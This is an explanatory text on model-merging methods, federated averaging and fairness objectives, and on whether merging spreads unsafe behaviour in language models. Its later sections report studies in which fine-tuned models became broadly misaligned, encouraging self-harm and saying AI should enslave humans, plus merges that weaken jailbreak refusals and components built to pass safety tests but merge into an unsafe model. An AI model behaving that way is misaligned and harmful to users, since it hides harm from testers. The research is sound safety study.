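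DARE (Yu et al., 2024) sets each entry of a component's update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, so the expected update stays the same. The random draw determines which components contribute to each parameter. Conflicts become rarer because two given components both keep their entries for a parameter only 1% of the time when p is 0.9. DARE-TIES replaces the trimming step in TIES with this random dropping, then elects a sign as TIES does.

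SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, comes from a 1985 method for animating rotations and combines two models at a time. It moves along an arc from one weight vector to the other instead of along a straight line. If the angle between vectors a and b is Ω, the point at a fraction t of the way is

[sin((1 − t)Ω) · a + sin(tΩ) · b] / sin Ω.

Halfway along, SLERP equals the plain average divided by cos(Ω/2). It therefore gives both models equal weight and scales every parameter of the average up by the same factor. Two fine-tunes of the same base model usually have almost parallel weight vectors, so this factor is very close to 1.

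Fisher-weighted averaging gives more weight to the model whose outputs depend more on the parameter. To measure this dependence for model i, the method takes examples from that model's task and samples an answer to each from the model's own probabilities. It then calculates the derivative of each answer's log-probability with respect to the parameter, squares it, and averages the squares over the examples to get Fᵢ. The merged parameter is Σ Fᵢθᵢ / Σ Fᵢ, where θᵢ is the parameter's value in model i.

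| Method | What gives a component votes | Merged update for +0.1, +0.1, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | One vote each | −0.1 |
| TIES, λ = 1, nothing trimmed | Size of its update; winners take all | −0.5 |
| DARE, p = ½, then averaging | One vote each, if drawn | From −0.33 to +0.13; −0.1 on average |
| DARE-TIES, p = ½ | Size of its update, if drawn; winners take all | −1 half the time, otherwise +0.2 or 0 |
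| SLERP, halfway | One vote each, two components only | About −0.2 for +0.1 and −0.5 |
| Fisher, sensitivities of 10, 10 and 1 | Sensitivity of its outputs | +0.07 |

A parameter's sensitivity depends on what the parameter does, but also on how confident the model is. If the parameter is the logit for a yes/no choice and the model gives "yes" probability p, its sensitivity is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an undecided model and 0.0099 for one that is 99% sure, so weighting by sensitivity gives the undecided model about 25 times as much weight.

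### Does the size of an update measure its importance?

Within a single fine-tuned model, the size of a parameter change is a reasonable guide to how much it matters. Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each of 11 fine-tuned models and found that average performance hardly changed. Reversing the signs of the largest 20% or 30% ruined performance, while reversing all the others had little effect.

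But the election compares sizes across fine-tunes, where a larger update isn't necessarily a more important one. A higher learning rate, more data or longer training can all produce larger updates. Trimming doesn't correct for this, because it keeps the same fraction of entries in every task vector. If we double one vector, the same entries survive trimming, but each counts twice as much in the election. A developer who trains the cost-cutter for longer may therefore unintentionally give it more influence over the merged model, much as a larger reward scale would.

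Yadav and colleagues also measured how much better the election could be. They trained one model on all 11 tasks together and used the signs of its updates in place of the elected ones. The merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the joint model's 73.1. Most of the gap between merging and joint training in that experiment therefore came from the choice of signs. (A developer who already has the joint model has no need to merge, so this is a diagnosis and not a remedy.)

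Much of the benefit of TIES comes from its averaging step, which leaves out the trimmed zeros. Counting those zeros lowered scores by 1.9 and 3.2 points in two settings, while removing the sign election lowered them by 1.4 and 1.1. If only one of eight component models has an update to a parameter, TIES keeps that update at full size, whereas a plain average divides it by eight.

Even orthogonal updates can conflict when their sizes differ. Averaging (1, 1) and (5, −5) gives (3, −2), which still points slightly in the direction of the smaller update, but TIES gives (3, −5), which points slightly against it.

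### A harm grader and a refuser

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two safety fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small language model, with equal weight given to each. The two fine-tunes had updates of very different sizes. One learned to grade medical prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, using about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a refusal model trained on only 9,000 examples, to match the grader.

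| | Grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Benign requests not refused | Grades correct, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refuser alone | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
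| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

In the full-data run, every merge kept most of the refuser's resistance to jailbreaks but lost most of the grader's accuracy. Guessing among four grades would be right 25% of the time, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade. The reference model, which had never learned the grading task, scored 0.3%.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) matched the plain average because the weights had barely changed direction. In every layer, their cosine similarity to the reference model's weights was above 0.99987, and the merging software switches to linear interpolation above 0.9995.

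The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.011, so the updates did not oppose each other overall. But the refuser's update was four to five times as large as the grader's in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that this difference in size caused the collapse. Their explanation fits TIES and DARE-TIES well, since the refuser's sign prevailed in 73.5% of the cases where the two updates had opposite signs.

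It is less convincing for the plain average, which halves both updates whatever their size. If the two tasks were perfectly disentangled, the merged model would grade prompts exactly like a model with half the grader's update and none of the refuser's. That model might also grade badly. Choudhary and colleagues don't report testing it, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from adding the refuser's update and how much from halving the grader's.

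The matched-data run is inconclusive. The share of large changes (above 0.002) in the refuser's update fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, yet grading did not recover under three of the four methods. Under the plain average it fell slightly, although a smaller refusal update should have interfered less. The result did reverse under DARE-TIES, where the merged model graded better and refused much less, and the researchers take this as causal support for their explanation. But DARE depends on a random draw, and they report only one figure for each merge. The new refuser was also weaker on its own, at 77.0% instead of 88.0%, so we can't separate the effect of its smaller update from that of its weaker habit. The researchers say a cleaner test would rescale the full-data updates to the same length before merging them.

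To find where the grading skill was lost, they also searched for a minimal set of attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) that each model needed. After plain averaging, 82% of the heads that only the refuser needed were still necessary, compared with 43% of those that only the grader needed. For SLERP, the figures were 71% and 67%. Since the two merged models have almost the same weights, the difference between their figures suggests that the search is too noisy to locate the damage.

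The experiment covers one small model, one pair of tasks and one set of weights. It is good evidence that near-orthogonal task vectors don't guarantee a balanced merge, but weaker evidence about what causes the imbalance.

### Fine-tunes found in the wild

Developers often merge models that other people have published, without knowing how they were trained. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 public fine-tunes for each of four Llama and Qwen models. These included models for mathematics, finance, Italian and home automation, and some modified not to refuse requests. The researchers merged random subsets and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. Before merging, only a quarter of the fine-tunes beat their reference model, and the average fine-tune scored 1.1 points below it.

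The table shows the average change from the reference model, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Model Stock moves the average back towards the reference model when the task vectors point in different directions. TSV-Merge and Iso-C reshape the main directions of each layer's update. Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably helps. (Adding a further step called Subspace Boosting gave a similar gain with 12 models, but large losses with two or four.)

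Yadav and colleagues had found the reverse order on their own benchmarks of seven language tasks for the T5 models and eight image tasks for CLIP.

| | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tunes | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher-weighted average | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
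| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

Part of the contradiction arises because "task arithmetic" refers to different methods. The software that Hitit and colleagues used divides the sum of the task vectors by their number, so their "task arithmetic" was a plain average. Plain averaging came last in the tests by Yadav and colleagues, whose default for task arithmetic was to add 0.4 times each task vector. With 12 models, this default would move the parameters 4.8 times as far as averaging does.

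The rest comes from what the researchers tested. Yadav and colleagues scored each merged model on the tasks its components had learned, which the reference models did poorly. The smaller CLIP model, for example, averaged 48% before fine-tuning and 90% after. A good merge therefore had to preserve large, specialised changes, which averaging shrinks. Hitit and colleagues tested general knowledge and reasoning, which the reference models already handled and most of the fine-tunes had damaged, so shrinking the updates helps there. Averaging twelve orthogonal task vectors of equal length gives a vector only 29% as long as each of them.

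TIES prevents much of this shrinkage, and in the study by Hitit and colleagues, its accuracy fell steadily as λ rose. They therefore set λ to 0.1 and kept only the top 10% of changes, which left the merged model so close to the reference that its accuracy could hardly change. Task arithmetic also became fragile when they stopped dividing by the number of models.

Where the fine-tuned models come from matters less than how the merge is tested. Yadav and colleagues also downloaded ten public fine-tunes of the language model BERT for each of three tasks, merged each set, and tested the result on the same task. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the plain average scored 59.9 and TIES scored 72.2.

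Hitit and colleagues attribute the newer methods' poor results to conflicts between unrelated fine-tunes. As a check, they merged three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes. With most methods, the merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three. This suggests the two fields can share a network. But the check compared merged models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much of any single specialist's skill survived.

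Even where averaging wins, the gains are small, and for one of the four reference models, the best single fine-tune beat the merge of all 12 by 0.58 points. Ilharco and colleagues also found small gains when they added each of 427 public task vectors to fine-tuned T5 models. They used held-out data to choose the best vector for each of four tasks, and gained an average of 0.5 points.

Cai and colleagues warn that average scores can hide the loss of a particular skill. In the full-data safety experiment, the mean of the grading and refusal scores is 38.9 for the grader, 44.4 for the refuser, and 46.9 for the plain average of their weights. The merged model has the highest mean, although it gets seven out of eight harm grades wrong.

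## Whose losses does federated averaging minimise?

A merge of finished fine-tunes happens once, but in federated learning a server merges its clients' models over and over while they train. Suppose a chain of shops wants one refund model trained on the records of all its branches, and the branches can't share their customers' data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging for problems like this, with mobile phones in place of branches. Each round has four steps:

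1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each client sends back its new weights but keeps its data.
4. The server averages the weights in proportion to the clients' amounts of data, and the average becomes the next round's model.

Keeping the data at the branch does not make it perfectly private. McMahan and colleagues note that if a model's inputs are simply the words in a text, an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed.

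The stated aim is to minimise

f(w) = Σ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ(w),

where Fₖ is the average loss on client k's nₖ examples and n is the total number of examples. This is a utilitarian rule in which a branch with 9,000 records counts nine times as much as a branch with 1,000. That is sensible when the branches disagree only about facts, but when their refund policies differ, it gives the busiest branch the most influence over the policy of all the others.

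Federated averaging minimises this sum exactly when each client takes a single gradient step on all its data before the server averages. The average of the clients' new weights is then the old weights minus a step along the average gradient. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps per round because communication is slow, and cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But from the second step on, each client computes its gradient at its own new weights instead of the shared ones, so training can end at different weights.

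### Two clients and one parameter

Take a model with one parameter, x, and two clients with equal amounts of data. Client 1 has a loss of x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and client 2 has a loss of 9(x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The sum of the two losses has a slope of x + 9(x − 1), so it is lowest at x = 0.9.

With a step size of 0.1, each local step multiplies client 1's distance from 0 by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and client 2's distance from 1 by 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.1. If both start from the shared x and take τ steps, client 1 sends back 0.9^τ · x and client 2 sends back 1 − 0.1^τ · (1 − x). Training settles when the average of the two equals the x they started from, which gives

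x = (1 − 0.1^τ) / [(1 − 0.9^τ) + (1 − 0.1^τ)].

| Local steps per round | Settles at x | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Until each client finishes | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Client 2 covers 90% of the distance to its optimum in the first step, so further steps hardly move it. Client 1 covers only 10% in one step but 65% in ten. Each extra local step therefore shifts influence towards client 1. When both clients train to convergence, the steepness of their losses no longer matters and the server averages their optima, 0 and 1, as it would in a one-shot merge of two fine-tunes.

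The egalitarian answer is x = 0.75, where both losses are 0.28. Four local steps would give x = 0.74, which is close only by coincidence.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, derive the general formula for clients with quadratic losses. With one parameter it becomes

x = Σ pᵢcᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ = 1 − (1 − ηHᵢ)^τᵢ.

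Here pᵢ is client i's share of the data, xᵢ its own optimum, Hᵢ the curvature of its loss, τᵢ its number of local steps and η the step size. cᵢ is the fraction of the distance to xᵢ that the client covers in a round.

When η is very small, cᵢ is close to ηHᵢτᵢ, so if all clients take the same number of steps, training settles very near the true minimum of the sum. In the two-client example, cutting the step size to 0.001 moves the ten-step answer from 0.61 back to 0.897, although training takes far longer.

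Smaller steps do not help when clients take different numbers of them. This is the main result of Wang and colleagues, who call the problem objective inconsistency. Federated averaging then minimises a different sum, in which each client's weight is proportional to pᵢτᵢ, its intended weight times its number of steps. The minimum of this sum can be arbitrarily far from the intended one. Clients that make the same number of passes over their data, in batches of the same size, take steps in proportion to how much data they have, so the amount of data counts twice, in both pᵢ and τᵢ. A branch with three times as many records as another should have 75% of the weight between them, but in effect has 90%.

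FedNova corrects for differences in how many steps clients take by dividing each client's change by its number of steps before averaging. It was tested on CIFAR-10, with the images unevenly divided among 16 clients that took between 16 and 408 steps per round. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.3% with plain gradient descent and from 65.3% to 73.3% with momentum. Accuracy was measured on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, so it reflects how well the model served the pooled data, not how well it served individual clients.

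FedNova is identical to federated averaging when all clients take the same number of steps, so it would leave the ten-step answer at 0.61. An older method, FedProx, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model during local training. A penalty of (x − x₀)²/2, where x₀ is the round's starting point, would move the answer only to 0.67. Wang and colleagues find that a stronger penalty reduces the inconsistency further but slows training.

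### Protecting the worst-off client

Minimising the intended sum may still leave some clients with a poor model. That sum may also be the wrong one to minimise, because the clients that supply the most training data aren't necessarily the ones that will use the model most. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) give the example of a model trained mainly on expensive phones with technical owners and then used mostly by other people. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats the true mixture of clients as unknown.

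Mohri and colleagues therefore minimise the loss under the worst mixture:

max over λ of Σ λₖFₖ(w),

where the weights λₖ are non-negative and sum to one. The worst mixture puts all its weight on whichever client has the highest loss, so this is the egalitarian rule unless the developer restricts λ. In the two-client example it gives 0.75.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, propose a range of compromises between the sum and the worst case. Their q-fair objective is

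Σ pₖ · Fₖ(w)^(q+1) / (q + 1).

Its gradient multiplies each client's gradient by Fₖ^q, so a client's weight rises and falls with its loss. Setting q to 0 gives the ordinary sum, and a very large q gives the worst-case rule. For the two clients, the minimum satisfies x/(1 − x) = 9^((q+1)/(2q+1)), so x is 0.90 when q is 0, 0.81 when q is 1, and 0.77 when q is 5.

The table shows accuracy before and after switching to each objective. The worst-off group is one category of people or clothing in the agnostic tests, and the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy in the q-fair tests.

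| Test | Worst-off group, ordinary | Worst-off group, fair | Average, ordinary | Average, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic: income (people with doctorates) | 69.6% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Agnostic: clothing (shirts) | 71.2% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| q = 5: vehicle sensors | 43.0% | 69.9% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| q = 1: synthetic data | 18.8% | 31.1% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| q = 1: sentiment of tweets | 15.9% | 23.0% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
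| q = 0.001: Shakespeare's plays | 39.7% | 42.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% |

The worst-off group gained every time, and the average fell by at most two points. Other clients can still lose accuracy when the average barely changes. In the vehicle test, accuracy for the best-served tenth of clients fell from 95.7% to 94.0%. The better-served group lost more when Mohri and colleagues trained a language model on documents and conversations. The agnostic objective cut perplexity on documents from 97 to 86 but raised it on conversations from 63 to 78.

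The gain on Shakespeare probably doesn't come from the fairness weighting. With q at 0.001, a client whose loss is ten times another's gets only 0.2% more weight, and the gain is within the variation between runs.

Li and colleagues also compared the q-fair and agnostic objectives directly. The best q-fair model correctly classified 74.4% of people with doctorates, against 73.0% for the agnostic model, and 74.7% of shirts, against 71.4%. Its average accuracy was slightly lower in both tests. The result is odd because the agnostic objective is the one designed to protect the worst-off group. Li and colleagues suspect that the agnostic objective takes longer to train because it isn't smooth, which may also explain why it did worse here.

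Worst-case training also has a problem with small clients, because its theoretical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a single phone may hold only a few hundred. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) therefore applies the worst-case rule to groups of clients. Whoever chooses the groups then decides whose losses can count as the worst, since a badly served client in a well-served group gets no protection.

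### A client that nobody can serve well

An example that Mohri and colleagues use in favour of their rule also shows its main weakness. Suppose two branches receive requests that look alike. The first always paid, while the second paid half the time, apparently at random. With equal weights, the ordinary objective produces a model that pays 75% of the time, with losses of 0.29 for the first branch and 0.84 for the second. The agnostic objective produces one that pays half the time, which raises the first branch's loss and lowers the second's, so that both are 0.69.

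The second branch's decisions are unpredictable, so no model could get that branch's loss below 0.69. The worst-case rule still gives the second branch exactly the model it would have trained alone, which lowers its loss by 0.14 and raises the first branch's by 0.41.

Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, propose a rule meant to resist clients with noisy data. They give each client a utility uᵢ equal to a constant minus its loss, with the constant large enough to keep the utility positive. A group S of the n clients can block a model θ if some other model θ′ satisfies

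(|S|/n) · uᵢ(θ′) ≥ uᵢ(θ)

for every client in S, with at least one strict inequality. A model that no group can block is core-stable. Two clients out of three can block a model only if another would multiply their utilities by at least 1.5, and one client alone would have to triple its utility. Every client is therefore sure of at least 1/n of the best utility that any model could give it.

To find such a model, we can look for a θ for which the sum Σ uᵢ(θ′)/uᵢ(θ) over all n clients is largest when θ′ = θ, where it equals n. If a group S could block θ with some other model θ′, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S| and at least one would be higher, so the members' ratios alone would add up to more than n, which is impossible. For concave utilities, the model with the highest product of utilities, which is the Nash bargaining solution among the clients, meets this condition because the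 gradient of Σ ln uᵢ is the sum of each utility's gradient divided by uᵢ.

Chaudhury and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three clients, the third of which has very noisy data. In round numbers, model A gives losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and model B gives 10, 10 and 900. Minimising either the total loss or the worst client's loss selects B. Suppose each client's utility is the worst loss it could suffer minus its actual loss, and that the worst possible loss is 20 for the first two clients and 2,000 for the third. Switching from B to A raises the first two clients' utilities from 10 to 19, a factor of more than 1.5, so they can block B. The third can't block A, because B raises its utility only from 1,000 to 1,100.

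The result depends on giving each client its own zero point. If we measure every client's utility from a loss of 2,000, the first two clients have 1,999 under A and 1,990 under B, and can no longer block B. The zero point also matters in the two-client example. With x between 0 and 1, the highest possible losses are 0.5 for client 1 and 4.5 for client 2. The product rule gives x = 0.5 if we measure each client's utility from its own highest loss, and about 0.89 if we measure both from 4.5.

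Chaudhury and colleagues report that their training method, CoreFed, came closer to core-stability than federated averaging did, while reaching similar accuracy. For neural networks, whose utilities aren't concave, they prove only that the method finds an approximately stable model within a local neighbourhood.

### When would a client rather train alone?

A model can be core-stable in this sense even if a client would gain by leaving. At x = 0.5, client 1 has 75% of its best possible utility but could have all of it by training alone. The model still counts as stable because the definition halves the utility of any client that leaves a group of two. Neither client in that example has any reason to take part, since each could reach a loss of zero without the other. Real clients have a reason to join when they have too little data to train a good model themselves.

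In *Model-sharing Games* (2020), Donahue and Kleinberg compare what clients gain from sharing with what they lose by compromising. They use a hedonic game, in which a player's gain depends only on who else is in its coalition (*Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning*, 2021). In their simplest case, each coalition trains one model that all its members use. The only stable arrangement is then for all clients to join one coalition if they have little data, or for each to train alone if they have a lot.

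A small calculation makes both results plausible. Suppose each branch wants to estimate its own average refund claim from n claims. Individual claims vary around the branch's true average with a variance of 10, and the true averages vary between branches with a variance of 1. A branch that works alone has an expected squared error of 10/n. If M branches pool equal amounts of data and all use the overall average, each has an expected squared error of

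1 + (10/n − 1)/M.

This falls as M grows if each branch has fewer than 10 claims, so every extra member helps, but it rises with M if each has more than 10, and each branch then does best alone.

Many researchers reply that clients don't have to accept a single compromise. Donahue and Kleinberg also consider clients that mix the shared model with their own. The errors below are for ten branches, each choosing its best mixture.

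| Claims per branch | Own estimate | Shared estimate | Best mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

With 50 claims each, branches that would have left now gain slightly by staying. The best mixture gives a branch's own estimate a weight of one third in the first case and five sixths in the second. Li and colleagues suggest another way to personalise. The server trains several models with different values of q, and each client keeps the one that does best on its own validation data.

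Personalisation works well for a phone keyboard, where one user's predictions don't affect anybody else's. It cannot settle what the chain's published refund policy should be, because all the branches have to follow the same one.

### Language models for groups that disagree

Developers face a similar choice when several groups want different answers from one language model. In *PluralLLM* (2025), each client is a group that trains a model of its members' preferences on its own question-and-answer data. A server combines the updates, and the researchers test the combined model on groups that took no part in training. Because the groups train locally before the server combines their updates, a group's influence could again depend on its number of local training steps as well as its share of the data.

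*APPA* (2026) instead combines the groups' rewards while training one shared policy, so the developer has to choose the aggregation rule explicitly. According to the paper, averaging the rewards leaves the model poorly aligned with the worst-served group, while maximising the lowest reward makes the model worse overall. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studies the same choice.

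APPA's own rule gives more weight to groups whose past rewards have been low, much as q-fair learning gives more weight to clients with high losses. The researchers tested it on two sets of opinion questions, using three small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. Alignment with the worst-served group was up to 28% higher than under averaging, and overall alignment was higher than under the minimum rule in most configurations. The paper doesn't claim that the rule beats averaging overall.

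Like the minimum over an ensemble of reward models, the minimum and adaptive rules need the groups' scores to share a zero point.

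## Does one misaligned component make a merged language model unsafe?

Developers who merge public fine-tunes often don't know what data each one learned from, so a merge may include a component that gives harmful answers. How much of that behaviour remains depends mainly on what the other components do and how much weight each one gets, though some kinds of harm fade faster than others.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

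In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Some encouraged users to harm themselves, and some said that AI should enslave humans. This was the first example of emergent misalignment. Only 6% of answers from the best open model for studying it were misaligned, and 33% were incoherent, which made the model hard to work with.

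Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced clearer cases in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models on ordinary questions paired with harmful answers about a single subject, either medicine, finance or extreme sports. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had GPT-4o score the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Fine-tunes of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, and less than 1% of their answers were incoherent. The effect appeared in all nine models tested, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters.

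The breadth of this misbehaviour is still disputed. One commenter objected that the training and test questions both ask for advice in plain English, so the model has to generalise less than when it is trained on code and tested in conversation. Turner and colleagues replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme is still a large step. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The same may be true of two components with the same misalignment score.

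### One misaligned parent or two

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged the public medical and financial fine-tunes of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. These fine-tunes are low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the reference model's weights frozen and adds an update to some of its weight matrices, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, an adapter of rank 16 has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The merged update is

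ΔW = (1 − λ) · ΔW₁ + λ · ΔW₂,

where ΔW₁ belongs to the misaligned model and ΔW₂ to its partner. In the main experiments with benign partners, Zhou and Rodolà first rescaled the partner's update to the same size as the misaligned one, so that a large update could not dominate the result.

Retention is the merged model's score divided by the original fine-tune's score, after subtracting the reference model's score from both. The reference models gave no misaligned answers, so if a fine-tune misbehaves on 40% of questions and the merged model on 10%, retention is 25%. When both parents were misaligned, the divisor was the weighted average of their rates.

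The table shows how much broad misalignment remained. The last row gives the result of drawing one component at random for each question.

| Partner's share of the merge (λ) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
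| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Random draw, benign partner | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

At equal weight, one misaligned parent out of two did not make these merged models broadly misaligned. Merges with a benign partner kept far less of the misaligned behaviour than choosing a parent at random would. When both parents were misaligned, the merge kept 83% to 96% of the behaviour at every weight tested, close to the 100% that a random choice would give.

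Averaging might preserve a behaviour that the merged models share. Suppose the medical update is (2, 2, 0) and the financial update is (2, 0, 2), where the first number is a change that causes broad misbehaviour. Their average is (2, 1, 1), which keeps the shared change at full strength and halves the others. Averaging the medical update with a benign one halves the harmful change too, which may leave too little of it to affect the model's answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier evidence for such a shared change. Separately fine-tuned models had similar internal directions associated with misalignment, and intervening on those directions changed the models' behaviour.

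However, the two parents may be more alike than misaligned models from unrelated sources, because Turner and colleagues generated both datasets with a language model and in the same format. Zhou and Rodolà also tested only merges of adapters, but emergent misalignment also appears after fine-tuning all the weights.

### Harm that a broad test can miss

Each misaligned fine-tune also had a narrow harmful skill, such as giving bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared how quickly this skill and the broad misalignment faded as they mixed in a benign adapter. They made 28 comparisons, using four fine-tunes and seven mixing weights. The narrow skill survived significantly better in 22 of them, and broad misalignment survived significantly better in none. Most of the six unclear results came from merges that barely changed the model or removed nearly all of both behaviours.

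For Qwen's medical fine-tune, the gap was largest at λ = 0.4, where the merged model kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow skill. If the original had given harmful answers to 40% of general questions and 40% of medical ones, the merged model would give them to 4% and 15%, so a tester who asked only general questions might pass it.

The result held in the same direction when the researchers changed the scoring cutoffs, and when they replaced the benign adapter with one for mathematics or one for retrieval. A person who scored 62 of the answers agreed with the main judge on 90% of them. But the narrow harm does not always outlast the broad harm by much. When the researchers merged the retrieval adapter without rescaling it, a 10% share removed both.

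Zhou and Rodolà suggest that the model stores the narrow skill more redundantly than broad misalignment. They kept random subsets of each fine-tuned model's weight changes, without merging it with another model. With 60% of the changes left, the narrow skill retained about 30% of its strength on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while broad misalignment retained at most about 10%. Keeping the largest changes did far less damage. The largest quarter preserved 74% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow skill, whereas a random quarter preserved neither.

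Schreiber and Goldstein found that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and that stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. Both findings fit the idea that broad misalignment needs more of the training update than the narrow skill does.

The merging method also matters. In a comparison on Qwen with λ at 0.1, plain averaging kept 85% of both behaviours, while TIES kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow skill. TIES removed more of the harm, but it also widened the gap between how much of each behaviour survived, which could mislead a tester.

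### An ability that needs joint training

Zhou and Rodolà's remaining experiment tested whether merging can produce an ability that both parents largely lack. It used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One parent had learned to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together. The test task, which none of the oracles had trained on, was to discover a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

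Neither parent found the secret word more than 9.5% of the time, but the jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time. The merges, which included weighted averages and TIES, found it between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. The best merge kept 84% of the jointly trained oracle's classification skill, but only 53% of its ability to find secret words.

Merging cannot reproduce most of the joint oracle's update. On the Qwen model, the best weighted sum of the parents' updates accounts for 37% of its squared length. Letting the weights differ between parts of the network raises this to 40%. The reference model scored zero with only the missing part added, but gradually adding that part to the best weighted sum raised accuracy almost linearly to 23.7%.

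This calculation proves that a weighted merge cannot reproduce the joint oracle's weights. It doesn't rule out a merge that matches the oracle's behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave alike, but every merge tested fell well short. If a behaviour, useful or harmful, appears only when one model learns two tasks together, a developer can't expect to discover it by testing a merge of two single-task models.

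Developers also cannot rely on testing the components separately, because *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build components that each pass safety tests but merge into an unsafe model.

### When merging weakens refusals

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, summarised in the subtitle of *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They merged general models that usually refuse harmful requests with specialists that refuse less often. One pair was Mistral and MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics specialist, and the other was Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, a biology specialist. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to count safe responses.

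| Safe responses | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Specialist alone | 64.8% | 48.3% |
| One model drawn at random | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| TIES, settings chosen by grid search | 72.7% | 89.3% |
| SLERP, settings chosen by grid search | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| TIES, evolutionary search on specialist data | 61.6% | 79.8% |
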